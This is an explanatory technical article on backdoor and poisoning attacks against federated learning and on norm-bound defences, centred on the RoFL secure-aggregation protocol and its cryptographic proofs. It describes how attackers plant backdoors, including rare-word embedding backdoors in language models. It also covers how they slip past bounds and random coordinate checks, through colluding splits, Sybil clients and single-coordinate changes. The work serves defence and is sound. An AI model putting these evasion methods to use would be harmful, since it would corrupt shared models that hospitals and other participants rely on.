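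In the three-client example with $B = 3$, C has to shrink its update to about (2.1, −2.1), which has length 2.97. The average is then (1.7, 0.3) instead of (21, −19). If C had sent zeros, the average would have been (1, 1), so C shifts it by 0.99, just under $B/n = 1$. The shift can be up to twice as large relative to the average with an honest update from C, because C also withholds what it would have contributed.

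The single-round backdoor attack described earlier, known as model replacement, shows why size matters. To replace the current model $w$ with a backdoored model $w^*$, the attacker sends

$$\beta\,(w^* - w)$$

where the boost factor $\beta$ cancels the averaging. With equal weights, $\beta = n$. If the model has nearly converged, the honest updates are small and the new global model is almost exactly $w^*$. Under a bound, $w^* - w$ can have length at most $B/\beta$. With 30 clients and $B = 3$, that leaves the attacker a change of length 0.1 in which to fit the backdoor. Whether 0.1 is enough is a question for experiments.

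### Two early papers with opposite answers

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) tested clipping together with added noise. The backdoor survived if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round (50 out of 1,000). Limits tight enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun and colleagues got a more favourable result on handwritten digits from 3,383 writers. The server selected 30 clients per round, always including one malicious client, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the bound and used projected gradient descent, repeatedly scaling its change back to the permitted length during training. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, while a bound of 5 failed to stop it,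 although adding a little random noise helped. Sun and colleagues concluded that clipping considerably limits the known backdoor attacks, but warned that better attacks within the bound might exist.

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors that got past norm clipping with one attack every ten rounds. These edge-case backdoors target inputs that hardly ever appear in anyone's data, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which the attacker labels as trucks. Even an attacker that only mislabelled data and otherwise followed the training rules succeeded against clipping, probably because it could plant the backdoor a little at a time.

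Honest training can erase a backdoor if it covers the same inputs, and the papers differed on whether it did. Sun and colleagues let honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, whereas in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues only the attacker had examples of such inputs. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half or nine-tenths of these edge-case examples with correct labels, the attack weakened in all five tasks, though it remained fairly strong at half.

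Wang and colleagues also have a theoretical argument against the premise that a backdoor needs a large change. An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make the model misclassify it. Suppose alterations of size $\varepsilon$ are enough to fool the model on $m$ target inputs. They prove that changing the weights of a single layer by at most

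$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

has the same effect on the unaltered inputs and leaves the model's behaviour on the ordinary examples as it was. Here $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations, which measures how close those activations are to being redundant. Neural networks usually have adversarial examples for small $\varepsilon$, so a small change of weights may suffice too. The theorem requires the activations for all examples, ordinary and targeted, to be linearly independent. That is impossible if there are more examples than neurons in the layer, so the result shows how a small backdoor can exist but doesn't predict its size in a real system.

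Attackers had another advantage with text models. When *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the tests of Sun and colleagues on Reddit comments, the backdoors still worked 60 to 70% of the time under a bound of 10. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack suited to language models, which store a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each word. The attacker poisons only the embeddings of rare words, which honest clients seldom update. The tightest bound that did not reduce ordinary accuracy slowed this backdoor a little during training but barely lowered its final success rate.

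### How RoFL tested both kinds of target

Lycklama and colleagues tried to resolve the contradiction by attacking common and rare inputs under the same conditions. Their digit recogniser used Federated-MNIST, with the same 3,383 writers and 30 clients per round. Their image classifier used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, divided unevenly among 100 clients, and the server selected 40 of them per round. Before the attacks began, the digit recogniser had already reached 88% accuracy and the image classifier 80%.

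The common targets were ordinary 7s, to be read as 1s, and green cars, to be classified as birds. The rare targets were 7s with a horizontal bar, from Swedish church records, and the Southwest planes. Every attacker knew the bound and used one of three strategies to adapt to it:

- Projected gradient descent is the method that Sun and colleagues used.
- Neurotoxin changes only weights that honest clients seldom update, which makes them less likely to overwrite the backdoor.
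- With Anticipate, the attacker simulates several future rounds on its own machine and chooses the update whose effect should survive them.

The table gives results for a bound of 1.5 times the median update length. The percentages are backdoor accuracy, the share of targeted test images that the model misclassifies as the attacker wants.

| Malicious clients | Target | Digits, 30 clients per round | Photographs, 40 clients per round |
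|---|---|---|---|
| One, in a single round | Common | Fails | Fails |
| One, in a single round | Rare | Fails | Fails |
| One, in every round | Common | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| One, in every round | Rare | 50% after about 75 rounds | 50% after about 500 rounds |
| Several, in every round | Common | Above 50% with 8 clients | Above 50% with 20 clients |

Without a bound, a single client that attacked in every round kept the success rate of the common backdoors above 95% on digits and above 80% on photographs. A bound therefore greatly hinders an attacker who wants to change how the model treats ordinary inputs. All three attack strategies failed about equally under a suitable bound, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on one weak attack.

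A limit on the largest coordinate (an L-infinity bound) also worked, and bounds of 0.01 for digits and 0.05 for photographs were sufficient. These are much looser than they look, because an update with $d$ coordinates of size $b$ has length $b\sqrt{d}$. The digit model has 44,426 parameters, so a bound of 0.01 still allows a length of 2.1.

Attacks that only try to ruin accuracy were easier to stop. Over 500 rounds, they reduced accuracy by less than 6% when the bound was below 15 times the median. They became effective at about 30 times the median, while backdoors had considerable success at 15 times.

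With the bound in place, model poisoning also lost most of its advantage over data poisoning. As the number of malicious clients grew, clients that only trained on mislabelled data reached at least 60% of the model poisoners' backdoor accuracy. An attacker who can achieve this by following the training procedure has less reason to break into the client's software.

### Why rare inputs escape

Images and text contain a few common kinds of example and many rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues draw on Vitaly Feldman's theory that a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on rare kinds of input. A model can learn what a 7 looks like from thousands of similar examples, but it has only a few barred 7s from which to learn that they are also 7s. If the attacker supplies all of those, the model learns the attacker's label.

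Honest clients don't correct a backdoor that targets rare inputs because nothing in their data contradicts it. When the digit recogniser was trained without a limit on update size, a backdoor planted in a single round almost disappeared within a few rounds if it targeted common inputs, but lasted at least 200 if it targeted rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues then tried images of random noise, which no honest client would have. Even with the limit, the model memorised the attacker's labels for these images almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds.

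Instead of finding naturally rare inputs, an attacker can create them by adding a small pattern of pixels, called a trigger, to ordinary ones. When Lycklama and colleagues added a trigger to their common targets, backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85 percentage points on digits and 25 on photographs. The "below 10%" row of the table is therefore much less reassuring if the attacker can also alter the inputs that the finished model will receive. An attacker who wants a bank's model to misread somebody else's cheque would need to get the trigger onto that cheque, but one who wants to get malicious traffic past an intrusion detector can add the trigger to its own traffic.

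A rough model helps to explain these results. Let $x_t$ be the distance that the global model has moved towards the backdoor by round $t$. In each round, $k$ malicious clients push it forward by $kB/n$ in total, and the honest clients undo a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,x_t + \frac{kB}{n}$$

The distance levels off at $kB/(n\lambda)$. Suppose $k = 1$ of $n = 30$ clients is malicious, $B = 1$, and the backdoor works once the distance reaches 0.5. If the honest clients undo 20% of the distance per round ($\lambda = 0.2$), it never exceeds 0.17 and the attack fails. If they undo only 1%, because the backdoor targets rare inputs and they have hardly any relevant data, the distance levels off at 3.3 and the attacker reaches 0.5 after 17 rounds. Four attackers would succeed even against the 20% correction, since the distance would then level off at 0.67. Halving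 $B$ would stop those four, but the single attacker targeting rare inputs would still succeed, after 36 rounds instead of 17.

An honest client with unusual data influences the shared model in the same way as an attacker. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, the model can learn about it only from that hospital's updates, a little at a time and without support from other clients. A bound tight enough to suppress every backdoor on rare inputs would also suppress this learning, so Lycklama and colleagues consider complete protection probably unattainable.

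### Choosing the bound

If the bound is too loose, the attacker can again scale up a malicious update. In the RoFL experiments, common backdoors succeeded at a bound of 10 for digits and 30 for photographs. If the bound is too tight, honest clients have to cut away most of their updates and the model learns slowly, which happened at 0.1 and 1 respectively. The workable range depends on the architecture, the training settings and the data. Honest updates also get shorter as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds may be too loose later.

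Lycklama and colleagues compute a new bound on update length in every round. Each selected client reports the length of its update, and the server multiplies the median of the reports by 1.5, because a bound at the median itself would affect half the clients. The bounds ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on photographs. These bounds stopped the common backdoors without slowing the main task. The multiplier still needs tuning, but it depends less on the model than a fixed length does. The reports reveal the length of each hidden update, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

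The clients don't have to prove that their reports are true, as long as most clients are honest. Suppose A and B report 2.24 and C reports 84.9. The median is 2.24, so the bound is about 3.4. If the bound were based on the mean instead, C's report would have raised it to 44.7.

A minority of clients can still move the median somewhat by reporting false lengths when honest lengths vary. If 10 out of 40 clients report enormous lengths, the median is higher than about two-thirds of the honest lengths instead of half, which loosens the bound. If the same 10 report zero, the median is higher than only about a third of them, so more of the honest clients have to shorten their updates, which can slow down training.

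*FTA* (2023), a paper on a backdoor attack, tested a bound set by another rule. The server discards the longest and shortest updates and uses the average length of the rest as the bound. On three image data sets, this weakened earlier attacks. FTA's own attack was less affected, because it uses a trigger that adapts to each input and so needs a much smaller change to the model.

Under any rule, some honest clients will exceed the bound. If the current model handles a client's data badly, the client's gradients will be large and its update will be long. Suppose a fourth hospital in the running example computes (4, 4), which has length 5.7. With $B = 3$, it has to scale the update down to (2.1, 2.1). This cuts its influence by almost half, possibly in a round when its data would have been most useful for training. If it doesn't clip the update, it can't produce a valid proof and loses all its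 influence for that round.

Wang and colleagues documented this kind of harm for other defences. Krum, a filter that accepts the update closest to its neighbours, never accepted an update from the honest clients that held correctly labelled Southwest planes. The researchers did not measure clipping, which should do less harm because a clipped update keeps its direction and part of its influence.

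### Several attackers, real or invented

A bound applies to each update separately, so attackers can divide a large update among themselves. Splitting C's (60, −60) would take 29 participants, each sending about (2.07, −2.07). With A and B there are 31 clients, and the average is (2.03, −1.84), far smaller than the (21, −19) that C achieved alone without a bound. If no update is longer than the bound $B$, their average can't be either. But the attackers determine almost all of the average's direction, and over enough rounds that may be enough for the attack to succeed.

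In the RoFL experiments, a common backdoor on digits had almost no success with two malicious clients out of 30, but its success rate rose above 50% with eight. Boosting mattered less as the number of attackers grew.

Some studies of coordinated attacks have credited the attack's design with the effect of having more attackers. In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on a different piece of the trigger, and several papers report that splitting the trigger makes the backdoor stronger. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, point out that these papers compared four attackers with one. In 875 training runs, they separated the two factors by also testing groups in which every attacker used the whole trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the configuration. Splitting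 the trigger among the same number of attackers, with both versions tuned equally, changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. In one test, the success rate of a single attacker attacking four times was within 6.1 points of that of four attackers attacking once each.

That agrees with the rough model above, in which only the number and size of the pushes matter. A norm bound limits the size. Limiting the number requires control over who may register and how often the server selects them. Lian and colleagues also describe an attack on networks of connected devices in which the colluders shrink each update while keeping the sum fixed. C would divide up an update the same way.

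If registration is weak, one attacker can register many fake clients. Deshmukh (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proposes two of these Sybil attacks on RoFL. In the first, the attacker registers enough fake clients that the server selects at least one in most rounds, which turns an occasional attack on rare inputs into a persistent one. In the second, the fake clients send large updates to raise the median size, which raises the bound. If C joins the three-client example three times and reports 84.9 each time, the median of the five reports is 84.9 and the bound rises to 127, so the update (60, −60) passes.

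Deshmukh neither implemented nor measured the attacks. He also acknowledges that an attacker with enough fake clients to control the median, as the second attack requires, already dominates the average. Inflating the bound may therefore speed up an attack that is succeeding anyway. The attack on rare inputs is more worrying because it needs far fewer fake clients. Credentials like those of VeilFL would hinder both attacks.

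### Tests from 2026

Recent experiments mostly confirm that size limits stop attackers from boosting their updates but prevent little else. *PVBRF-ID* (2026) describes a system that trains a detector for intrusions into oilfield networks. In its experiments, an attacker planted a backdoor that made the detector treat malicious traffic as normal. The attacker's updates were small and pointed in much the same direction as honest ones, so the backdoor succeeded every time when the aggregation rule checked only update size, and 99% of the time with clipping alone. When the attacker tripled its update, the update still passed a loose bound and the backdoor succeeded 90% of the time, but clipping reduced that to about 5%.

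Clipping combined with random noise and a limit on the total did work against the unboosted attack, but it made the detector perform worse. A moderate amount of noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to 15% and lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed intrusions and false alarms, from 0.708 to 0.680. Doubling the noise reduced the success rate to 9% and the F1 score to 0.615.

The benchmark *BackDFL* (2026) tests norm clipping against three attacks in decentralised learning, where clients exchange updates with their neighbours and there is no central server. On CIFAR-10, two of the attacks peaked at success rates of 24 to 39%, but the third, IBA, reached 79 to 84%. IBA also defeated every other defence tested there, so its success is weak evidence against norm bounds in particular. Against the two weaker attacks, clipping did worse on photographs of traffic signs than on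 CIFAR-10, with peak success rates of 29 to 58%.

George, Mishra and Abidin (2026), in *PoCoFL*, call the norm bound a useful policy but note that harmful updates can stay within it. Their verification framework lets a federation choose richer rules.

### How often an attacker gets a turn

Researchers now largely agree on what happens when one attacker takes part in many rounds, but whether this happens in practice remains an open question. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers have assumed unrealistically powerful attackers. In many papers, the attacker controls a quarter of all clients, which for a keyboard app with a billion installations would mean 250 million phones.

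They consider 0.01% of clients a realistic maximum for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software, and 0.1% for data poisoning. In a population of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000. At their estimate of $25 per device, these would cost the attacker $2.5 million, not counting the software's development and maintenance. They add that someone with that much control over so many phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

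Random selection limits how often an attacker can take part. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server selects 50 per round, a malicious client appears in about 0.5% of rounds. If the server selects 5,000, at least one appears in about 39% of rounds, but each client's update has only 1/5,000 of the weight.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks on overall accuracy in simulations with 1,000 to 34,000 clients. Under a norm bound, the model lost less than 1% of accuracy in most settings, even with 1% of clients compromised. The bound worked about as well as more elaborate filters and required no more server computation than plain averaging. In a longer test with 0.1% of clients poisoning the model, however, the norm-bounded model had lost up to 5% of accuracy after 5,000 rounds, while models protected by two of the filters had lost none. The researchers didn't test backdoors and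 assumed that the operator had already dealt with Sybil attacks, so their results can't settle the dispute about rare inputs.

Lycklama and colleagues apply the same reasoning to backdoors. They estimate that a persistent attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients, which in a large phone deployment means hundreds of thousands of devices. Wang and colleagues planted their backdoors with 0.5 to 1% of clients, which is at least 50 times the maximum that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning and at least five times their maximum for data poisoning. However, Wang and colleagues also found that less frequent attacks were slower but still worked if training went on long enough, and a keyboard model may train for years. For phones, the protection against rare backdoors therefore comes mainly from the large number of clients, while the bound prevents an attacker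 from succeeding after being selected only once.

A federation of 30 hospitals doesn't have that crowd and typically includes every member in every round, so a single malicious member can attack each time, like the persistent attacker in the RoFL experiments. Shejwalkar and colleagues think model poisoning is unlikely in this setting because the members have signed contracts, maintain their software professionally and risk criminal liability. Their argument is weaker for mislabelled data, which can enter a hospital's records without anyone breaking into its systems. In the RoFL experiments, mislabelled data alone was enough to plant backdoors on rare inputs while the updates stayed within the bound.

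## Proving an exact size limit: the RoFL construction

RoFL adds norm-bound proofs to secure aggregation with a single server. Lycklama and colleagues released it in 2021 and published the final version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023. RoFL can limit either an update's largest coordinate or its length. The server sets the limit from the median of the lengths that clients report, as in the attack experiments above, or from an update it computes on public data.

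A round has six steps:

1. The clients agree on pairwise masks, as in ordinary secure aggregation.
2. Each client trains, shortens its update if necessary, and rounds the coordinates to small whole numbers.
3. The client hides every coordinate in a commitment that includes its mask. It sends the commitments with proofs about their contents.
4. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the clients' commitments together.
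5. The clients that are still online help the server work out what is left of the masks.
6. The server checks that the masks add up correctly, removes what is left of them and recovers the total.

### Why ordinary masking cannot support the proof

In the masking example, client C sent (867, 989) if its update was (2, 2) and (925, 927) if it was (60, −60). Suppose C's update is (60, −60), and it sends (925, 927) with a proof that (2, 2) is short. The proof is valid, but nothing ties it to the masked vector. C can claim that its masks added up to (923, 925), and the server can't refute this because it doesn't know the masks. For any update, some mask would produce (925, 927), so sending a masked vector doesn't commit C to a particular update.

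To close this gap, C could prove that it derived its mask correctly. But the proof would have to cover every key agreement and every number that the mask generator produced, and Lycklama and colleagues consider that overhead prohibitive. Another system, zPROBE, did write the generator as a circuit. According to *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023), the overhead was so high that zPROBE's experiments checked only a random subset of the entries.

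RoFL requires only a weaker condition. The server must check that the clients' masks add up to the total mask it removes at the end. If C's mask is too large by 5 and an accomplice's is too small by 5, the total is still right.

To check the sum, the server needs a value derived from each mask that it can add to the others without learning the mask itself. Ordinary masking provides no such value. Sending a masked zero would reveal the mask, since 0 + $r$ = $r$, and the server could then subtract $r$ from the client's masked vector and read the update.

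### Putting the masks in the exponent

RoFL uses ElGamal commitments, which take their name from Taher ElGamal's encryption scheme of 1985. For a coordinate $w$ with mask $r$, the client sends the pair

$$(g^w h^r,\ g^r)$$

The left part is a Pedersen commitment to $w$ with the mask in place of the usual random number. The right part, here called the check value, is the trace of the mask that ordinary masking does not provide. Multiplying check values adds the masks in their exponents, but nobody can feasibly recover a mask from its check value.

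The earlier toy group, with $g = 2$, $h = 3$, multiplication modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11, shows how this works for the first coordinate. Suppose all three clients are honest and have the values 2, 1 and 2. The pairwise masks are 7 for A and B, 9 for A and C, and 10 for B and C.

| Client | Value | Mask, modulo 11 | Commitment | Check value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 + 9 = 5 | 6 | 9 |
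| B | 1 | −7 + 10 = 3 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 2 | −9 − 10 = 3 | 16 | 8 |
| Combined | 5 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The check values multiply to 1, which is 2⁰, so the masks cancel. The commitments multiply to 9, which is 2⁵ modulo 23, so the total is 5.

If C uses the mask 4 instead of 3, its check value is 16 and the product becomes 2 instead of 1. The server then abandons the round and starts another with different clients. It can't tell from the product which client was at fault, so a saboteur could spoil several rounds without being identified. Bell and colleagues address this weakness in ACORN-robust, a version of their protocol in which both clients in a pair commit to the mask they share. If the two commitments differ, the server can identify and exclude the cheating client, as long as the other is honest.

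C could also try using 4 as the mask in the commitment and 3 in the check value. To rule this out, each client proves that the commitment and the check value contain the same mask $r$. The proof extends the Schnorr protocol described earlier, in which the client sends $a = g^s h^t$ and answers the challenge $e$ with $z$ and $y$. Here the client also sends $a' = g^t$, and the server also checks that $g^y = a' \cdot D^e$, where $D$ is the check value. Since the same $y$ must satisfy both the original equation and this one, the masks must be equal. The client needs a separate well-formedness proof for each coordinate.

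The check value ties the commitment to a single value. A's commitment 6 alone could contain any value, but the check value 9 is only possible if $r = 5$, so the committed value must be 2. No client can open such a pair in two ways, however much computing power it has. But sending the check value also makes secrecy depend on the difficulty of computing with hidden exponents, whereas a Pedersen commitment alone hides the value unconditionally.

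RoFL handles dropouts with the existing protocols for sharing and recovering keys. Suppose B disappears before sending its pair. The server uses the shares to reconstruct the combined mask of A and C, which is 5 + 3 = 8. Their check values multiply to 72, which equals 3 modulo 23. Since 2⁸ also equals 3 modulo 23, the check values match the combined mask. The commitments of A and C multiply to 4. The server divides this by 3⁸, which equals 6 modulo 23, and gets 16, or 2⁴, so A and C have a total of 4.

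### Recovering the total from the exponent

After removing the masks, the server holds $g$ raised to the total and has to find the exponent. This is the discrete logarithm problem, which the scheme relies on being hard, but it is easy here because the total is small. If 48 clients each send an 8-bit number, there are only about 12,000 possible totals, and the server can look up the right one in a table of powers. For a 32-bit total, standard methods need on the order of 65,000 steps, since their work grows with the square root of the number of possible totals.

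The server can't use this trick to read A's coordinate from A's commitment. The coordinate is just as small, but the factor $h^r$ makes the commitment look like a random element of the group.

### Limiting the largest coordinate

To keep the numbers small, RoFL compresses each parameter to 8 or 16 bits by probabilistic rounding. A value three-tenths of the way from one step to the next rounds up with probability 0.3, so the rounding errors average out over many clients. In tests with 8 bits, this compression lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

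The client then proves that every coordinate lies in the permitted interval. Bulletproofs can do this directly on the left part of each ElGamal pair, because it is an ordinary Pedersen commitment. They also merge the proofs for all $\ell$ coordinates into one. If each coordinate has $b$ bits, the merged proof contains

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 \ell) + 4$$

group elements, plus a few numbers. With 8 bits and 262,144 coordinates, that makes 46 group elements. Separate proofs would need 10 per coordinate, or 2.6 million. Doubling the size of the model adds only two elements to the merged proof.

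Lycklama and colleagues compared this design with alternatives on a vector of 8,192 coordinates. Keeping the ElGamal pairs but proving the limit with Groth16 made the client's work 111 times slower, because the proof has to express the commitments as a circuit. A lattice-based encoding suited Groth16 better, but proving still took 38 times as long as in RoFL.

Groth16's proofs, however, were more than 5,000 times smaller than RoFL's, and the server could check them at least 57 times faster. Well-formedness proofs make up about 99.9% of the size of RoFL's proofs. Since the client is usually the weaker machine, Lycklama and colleagues accepted a larger upload to reduce the client's computation. They also avoided Groth16's trusted setup.

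### Limiting the length without wraparound

The proof system computes modulo a prime, so a large sum of squares can wrap around to a small value. To prove a limit on length, it is therefore not enough to commit to the square of each coordinate, multiply these commitments to get a commitment to the sum, and prove that the sum is below $B^2$.

Suppose the prime is 101 and the limit is $B = 3$, so the squared length must be below 9. If a client sends (10, 1), the squared length is 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps around to 0. The update is more than three times the limit, but its length appears to be zero, so it would pass any limit. An update with a single coordinate of 45 also passes, because 45² = 2025 is 5 modulo 101, the same squared length as A's honest update (2, 1).

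A larger prime doesn't remove the problem, because square roots modulo a prime are easy to compute. For any large value $a$, an attacker can look for a $y$ such that $a^2 + y^2$ wraps around to a small number. With a prime of realistic size, this $y$ is usually enormous, so a lone attacker would only make the total impossible to decode. Two colluding attackers can avoid this by sending $(a, y)$ and $(a, -y)$. Both vectors appear short, but the enormous coordinates cancel and the vectors add up to $(2a, 0)$. Modulo 101, for example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) both appear to have length zero, but they add up to (20, 0).

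RoFL prevents this by requiring a range proof for every coordinate as well as for the sum of the squares. If no coordinate exceeds 3 in absolute value, two squares add up to at most 18 and can't reach 101. In general, the prime has to be larger than $\ell B^2$. With 262,144 coordinates below 2⁸, the sum of squares stays below 2³⁴, whereas the prime in RoFL is around 2²⁵². The extra requirement doesn't restrict honest clients any further, because a vector of length less than $B$ can't have a coordinate of size $B$ or more.

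The complete proof of length has four parts. Let $c = g^w h^r$ be the existing commitment to a coordinate.

1. The client gives the range proof for all coordinates, as for a limit on the largest one.
2. For each coordinate, it sends a further commitment $c' = g^{w^2} h^{r'}$ to the square.
3. It proves that $c'$ really contains the square of what $c$ contains.
4. The server multiplies all the $c'$ together, and the client proves that the sum inside lies below $B^2$.

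The proof that $c'$ contains a square uses the fact that raising $c$ to the power $w$ gives $g^{w^2} h^{wr}$. Therefore

$$c' = c^{\,w}\, h^{\,r' - wr}$$

The client uses another Schnorr-style proof to show that it knows exponents that express $c'$ as a power of $c$ times a power of $h$, and that the exponent on $c$ is the value committed to in $c$.

In the toy group, A's first coordinate is 2 with mask 5, so $c = 6$. A commits to the square, 4, with $r' = 7$ and gets 2⁴ · 3⁷, which is 9 modulo 23. The other formula gives the same result, since $r' - wr$ is 7 − 10 = −3, or 8 modulo 11, and 6² · 3⁸ is also 9 modulo 23. For its second coordinate, 1, A commits to the square with randomness 1 and gets 2 · 3 = 6. The server multiplies 9 by 6 and gets 8 modulo 23, which is a commitment to 5 with randomness 8. A has to prove that this hidden 5 is below 9.

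A length proof takes the client only 2 to 8% longer than a proof about the largest coordinate, because range proofs take up most of the time in both. It increases the upload by about half, since every coordinate needs a second commitment and a proof that this commitment contains the coordinate's square.

### How the costs grow

Let $\ell$ be the number of parameters and $m$ the number of clients in a round. Ignoring constant factors, each client's work grows as follows.

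| Method | Client's communication | Client's computation |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | $\ell$ | $\ell$ |
| Masks shared with every other client | $\ell + m$ | $\ell m$ |
| Masks shared with a few other clients | $\ell + \log m$ | $\ell \log m$ |
| RoFL | $\ell + \log m$ | $\ell \log m$ |

RoFL's computation and communication therefore grow no faster than those of the masking protocol it builds on. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025), which describes a newer system with similar proofs, reports that RoFL's server does order $\ell m$ computation and that the protocol takes six rounds of communication.

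RoFL has large constant factors. Ordinary masking adds one number to each coordinate, while RoFL computes several powers in a large group and then proves statements about them. Bell and colleagues particularly criticise the separate commitment for each coordinate, because it makes the upload proportional to the size of the model. Lycklama and colleagues try to reduce the overhead by checking fewer coordinates, shrinking the update, and moving the server's work to a time when the server would otherwise be idle.

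### Checking only some of the coordinates

The server can detect a malicious update that exceeds the limit in many coordinates without checking every coordinate. After the client has sent its commitments, the server picks some coordinates at random and asks for a range proof that covers only those. The client can no longer change the committed values, so it can't produce a valid proof if even one of the chosen coordinates exceeds the limit.

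Suppose $v$ of the $\ell$ coordinates break the limit and the server checks $k$. The probability that it misses all of them is

$$\frac{\binom{\ell - v}{k}}{\binom{\ell}{k}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{v}{\ell}\right)^{k}$$

If 0.5% of the coordinates exceed the limit, each check has a 0.995 probability of missing them. The probability that all 3,700 checks miss them is 0.995³⁷⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁸.

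The number of checks depends on the share of bad coordinates and hardly at all on the size of the model. 3,700 checks cover about a fifth of the update for a model with 19,000 parameters, but only 1.4% for one with 262,000. For the larger model, this cuts the number of range proofs about 70-fold, but the client's total work falls only 17-fold because the client still has to commit to every coordinate. The size of the upload hardly changes.

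The server has to make the random choice. If the client derived the selection from a hash of its commitments, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, it could keep changing the randomness in one commitment until the selection missed the bad coordinates. A client that can make hundreds of millions of attempts would probably succeed, even if each attempt had only a one-in-10⁸ chance.

Everything depends on the assumption that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its coordinates. With 262,000 parameters and 3,700 checks, the chance of detection falls quickly below that share:

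| Coordinates over the limit | Share of the update | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,310 | 0.5% | All but about 1 in 10⁸ |
| 100 | 0.04% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.004% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 1.4% |

Lycklama and colleagues support the assumption with measurements. In their single-round backdoor attack on the digit recogniser, 82% of the malicious update's coordinates exceeded the limit. They also tested an attacker who tries to avoid detection by boosting only the largest coordinates and clipping the rest to the limit. On photographs, this attack always succeeded with at least 10% of the coordinates over the limit, but less than half the time with 5%, and never with 2% or less. On digits, the attacker needed fewer coordinates over the limit, but still more than 2%.

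So 0.5% leaves a reasonable margin against the backdoors Lycklama and colleagues tried. But those attacks all started with an ordinary backdoored model and then trimmed it. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an attack that changes very few parameters, perhaps only one, but they expect it would have to be extremely sophisticated.

That seems too optimistic if an attacker only wants to ruin the model. An image classifier typically adds a constant to its score for each class. If one client makes the constant for "bird" large enough, the model labels every picture as a bird. This simple attack changes only one coordinate, and the random checks would miss it 98.6% of the time. The server would soon detect that the model had stopped working, but it couldn't tell which client was responsible. Bell and colleagues make the same objection to zPROBE's random checks, arguing that one or a few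 large changes can corrupt a model.

Checking a random subset of coordinates cannot enforce a limit on a vector's length. A single unchecked coordinate can make the sum of squares wrap around, so an attacker could put any values in the rest of the vector and use that coordinate to make the vector look short. Even two accomplices with one such coordinate each would escape detection about 97% of the time.

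### Training in a random subspace

The length proof gets cheaper if the update has fewer coordinates. Before training, the server fixes a starting model $W_0$ and a random matrix $P$ with $\ell$ rows and a much smaller number $d$ of columns. The clients train only a vector $v$ of $d$ numbers, and the full model is

$$W = W_0 + Pv$$

They commit to changes in $v$ and prove statements about those, so both computation and upload shrink with $d$.

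The columns of $P$ have length 1 and are perpendicular, so multiplying by $P$ doesn't change a vector's length. Take a model with two parameters and let $P$ be the single column (0.6, 0.8). If a client changes $v$ by 2.5, the model changes by (1.5, 2), which also has length 2.5. Proving a limit on the change to $v$ therefore proves the same limit on the length of the full update. The largest coordinate changes, however, from 2.5 to 2, so Lycklama and colleagues combine this method only with limits on length.

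The drawback is that the model can move only in the directions that $P$ contains. The server has to find a suitable $d$ for each task, and accuracy drops somewhat. The next table shows how much each method sped up a training round. For the two largest models, the times without savings are extrapolated.

| Task | Parameters | Speedup from random checks | Speedup from the subspace | Accuracy without and with the subspace |
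|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19,000 | 6-fold | 5-fold | 99%, 97% |
| Photographs, small model | 62,000 | 7-fold | 5-fold | 60%, 58% |
| Photographs, large model | 273,000 | 17-fold | 11-fold | 85%, 82% |
| Shakespeare text | 818,000 | 5-fold | Not tested | – |

Random checks helped less with the text model because training took up much of the round, and the checks don't speed up training.

### Verifying while the next round trains

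The server can decode the total, compute the new model, and send it out before checking the proofs. It then checks the old round's proofs while the clients train. If a proof is invalid, the server abandons the new round and restores the earlier model. Lycklama and colleagues call this optimistic continuation.

This creates a risk for honest clients, who would train on the new model before anyone had checked it. A malicious client may have replaced it with one designed to make the honest clients' next updates reveal their training data. The server therefore verifies the previous round before it starts removing the new round's masks. If verification fails, the updates computed on the suspect model stay hidden.

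The overlap produced a speedup of 39% for the large photograph model and 18% for the text model. For the text model, checking the proofs added no time to the round, because training and creating new proofs took longer.

### What RoFL assumes about the server

RoFL assumes less about the server for privacy than for correctness. Its privacy guarantee allows for a malicious server that departs from the protocol and colludes with some of the clients. According to Lycklama and colleagues, such a server still learns only the total of the updates and that each update respects the limit. The correctness guarantee allows malicious clients to do anything, but it requires the server to follow the protocol.

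Lycklama and colleagues say that RoFL inherits its privacy from the underlying masking protocols. Ma and colleagues object that nobody has formally proved this and that the usual method of proof doesn't carry over. In that method, a simulator is given only the final total and has to produce messages that look real to the server. After seeing the clients' messages, a malicious server can influence which clients count as dropouts, so the simulator has to send masked updates before it has the total they should add up to. With ordinary masking, the simulator can make the masked updates match the total afterwards by choosing the mask generator's output.

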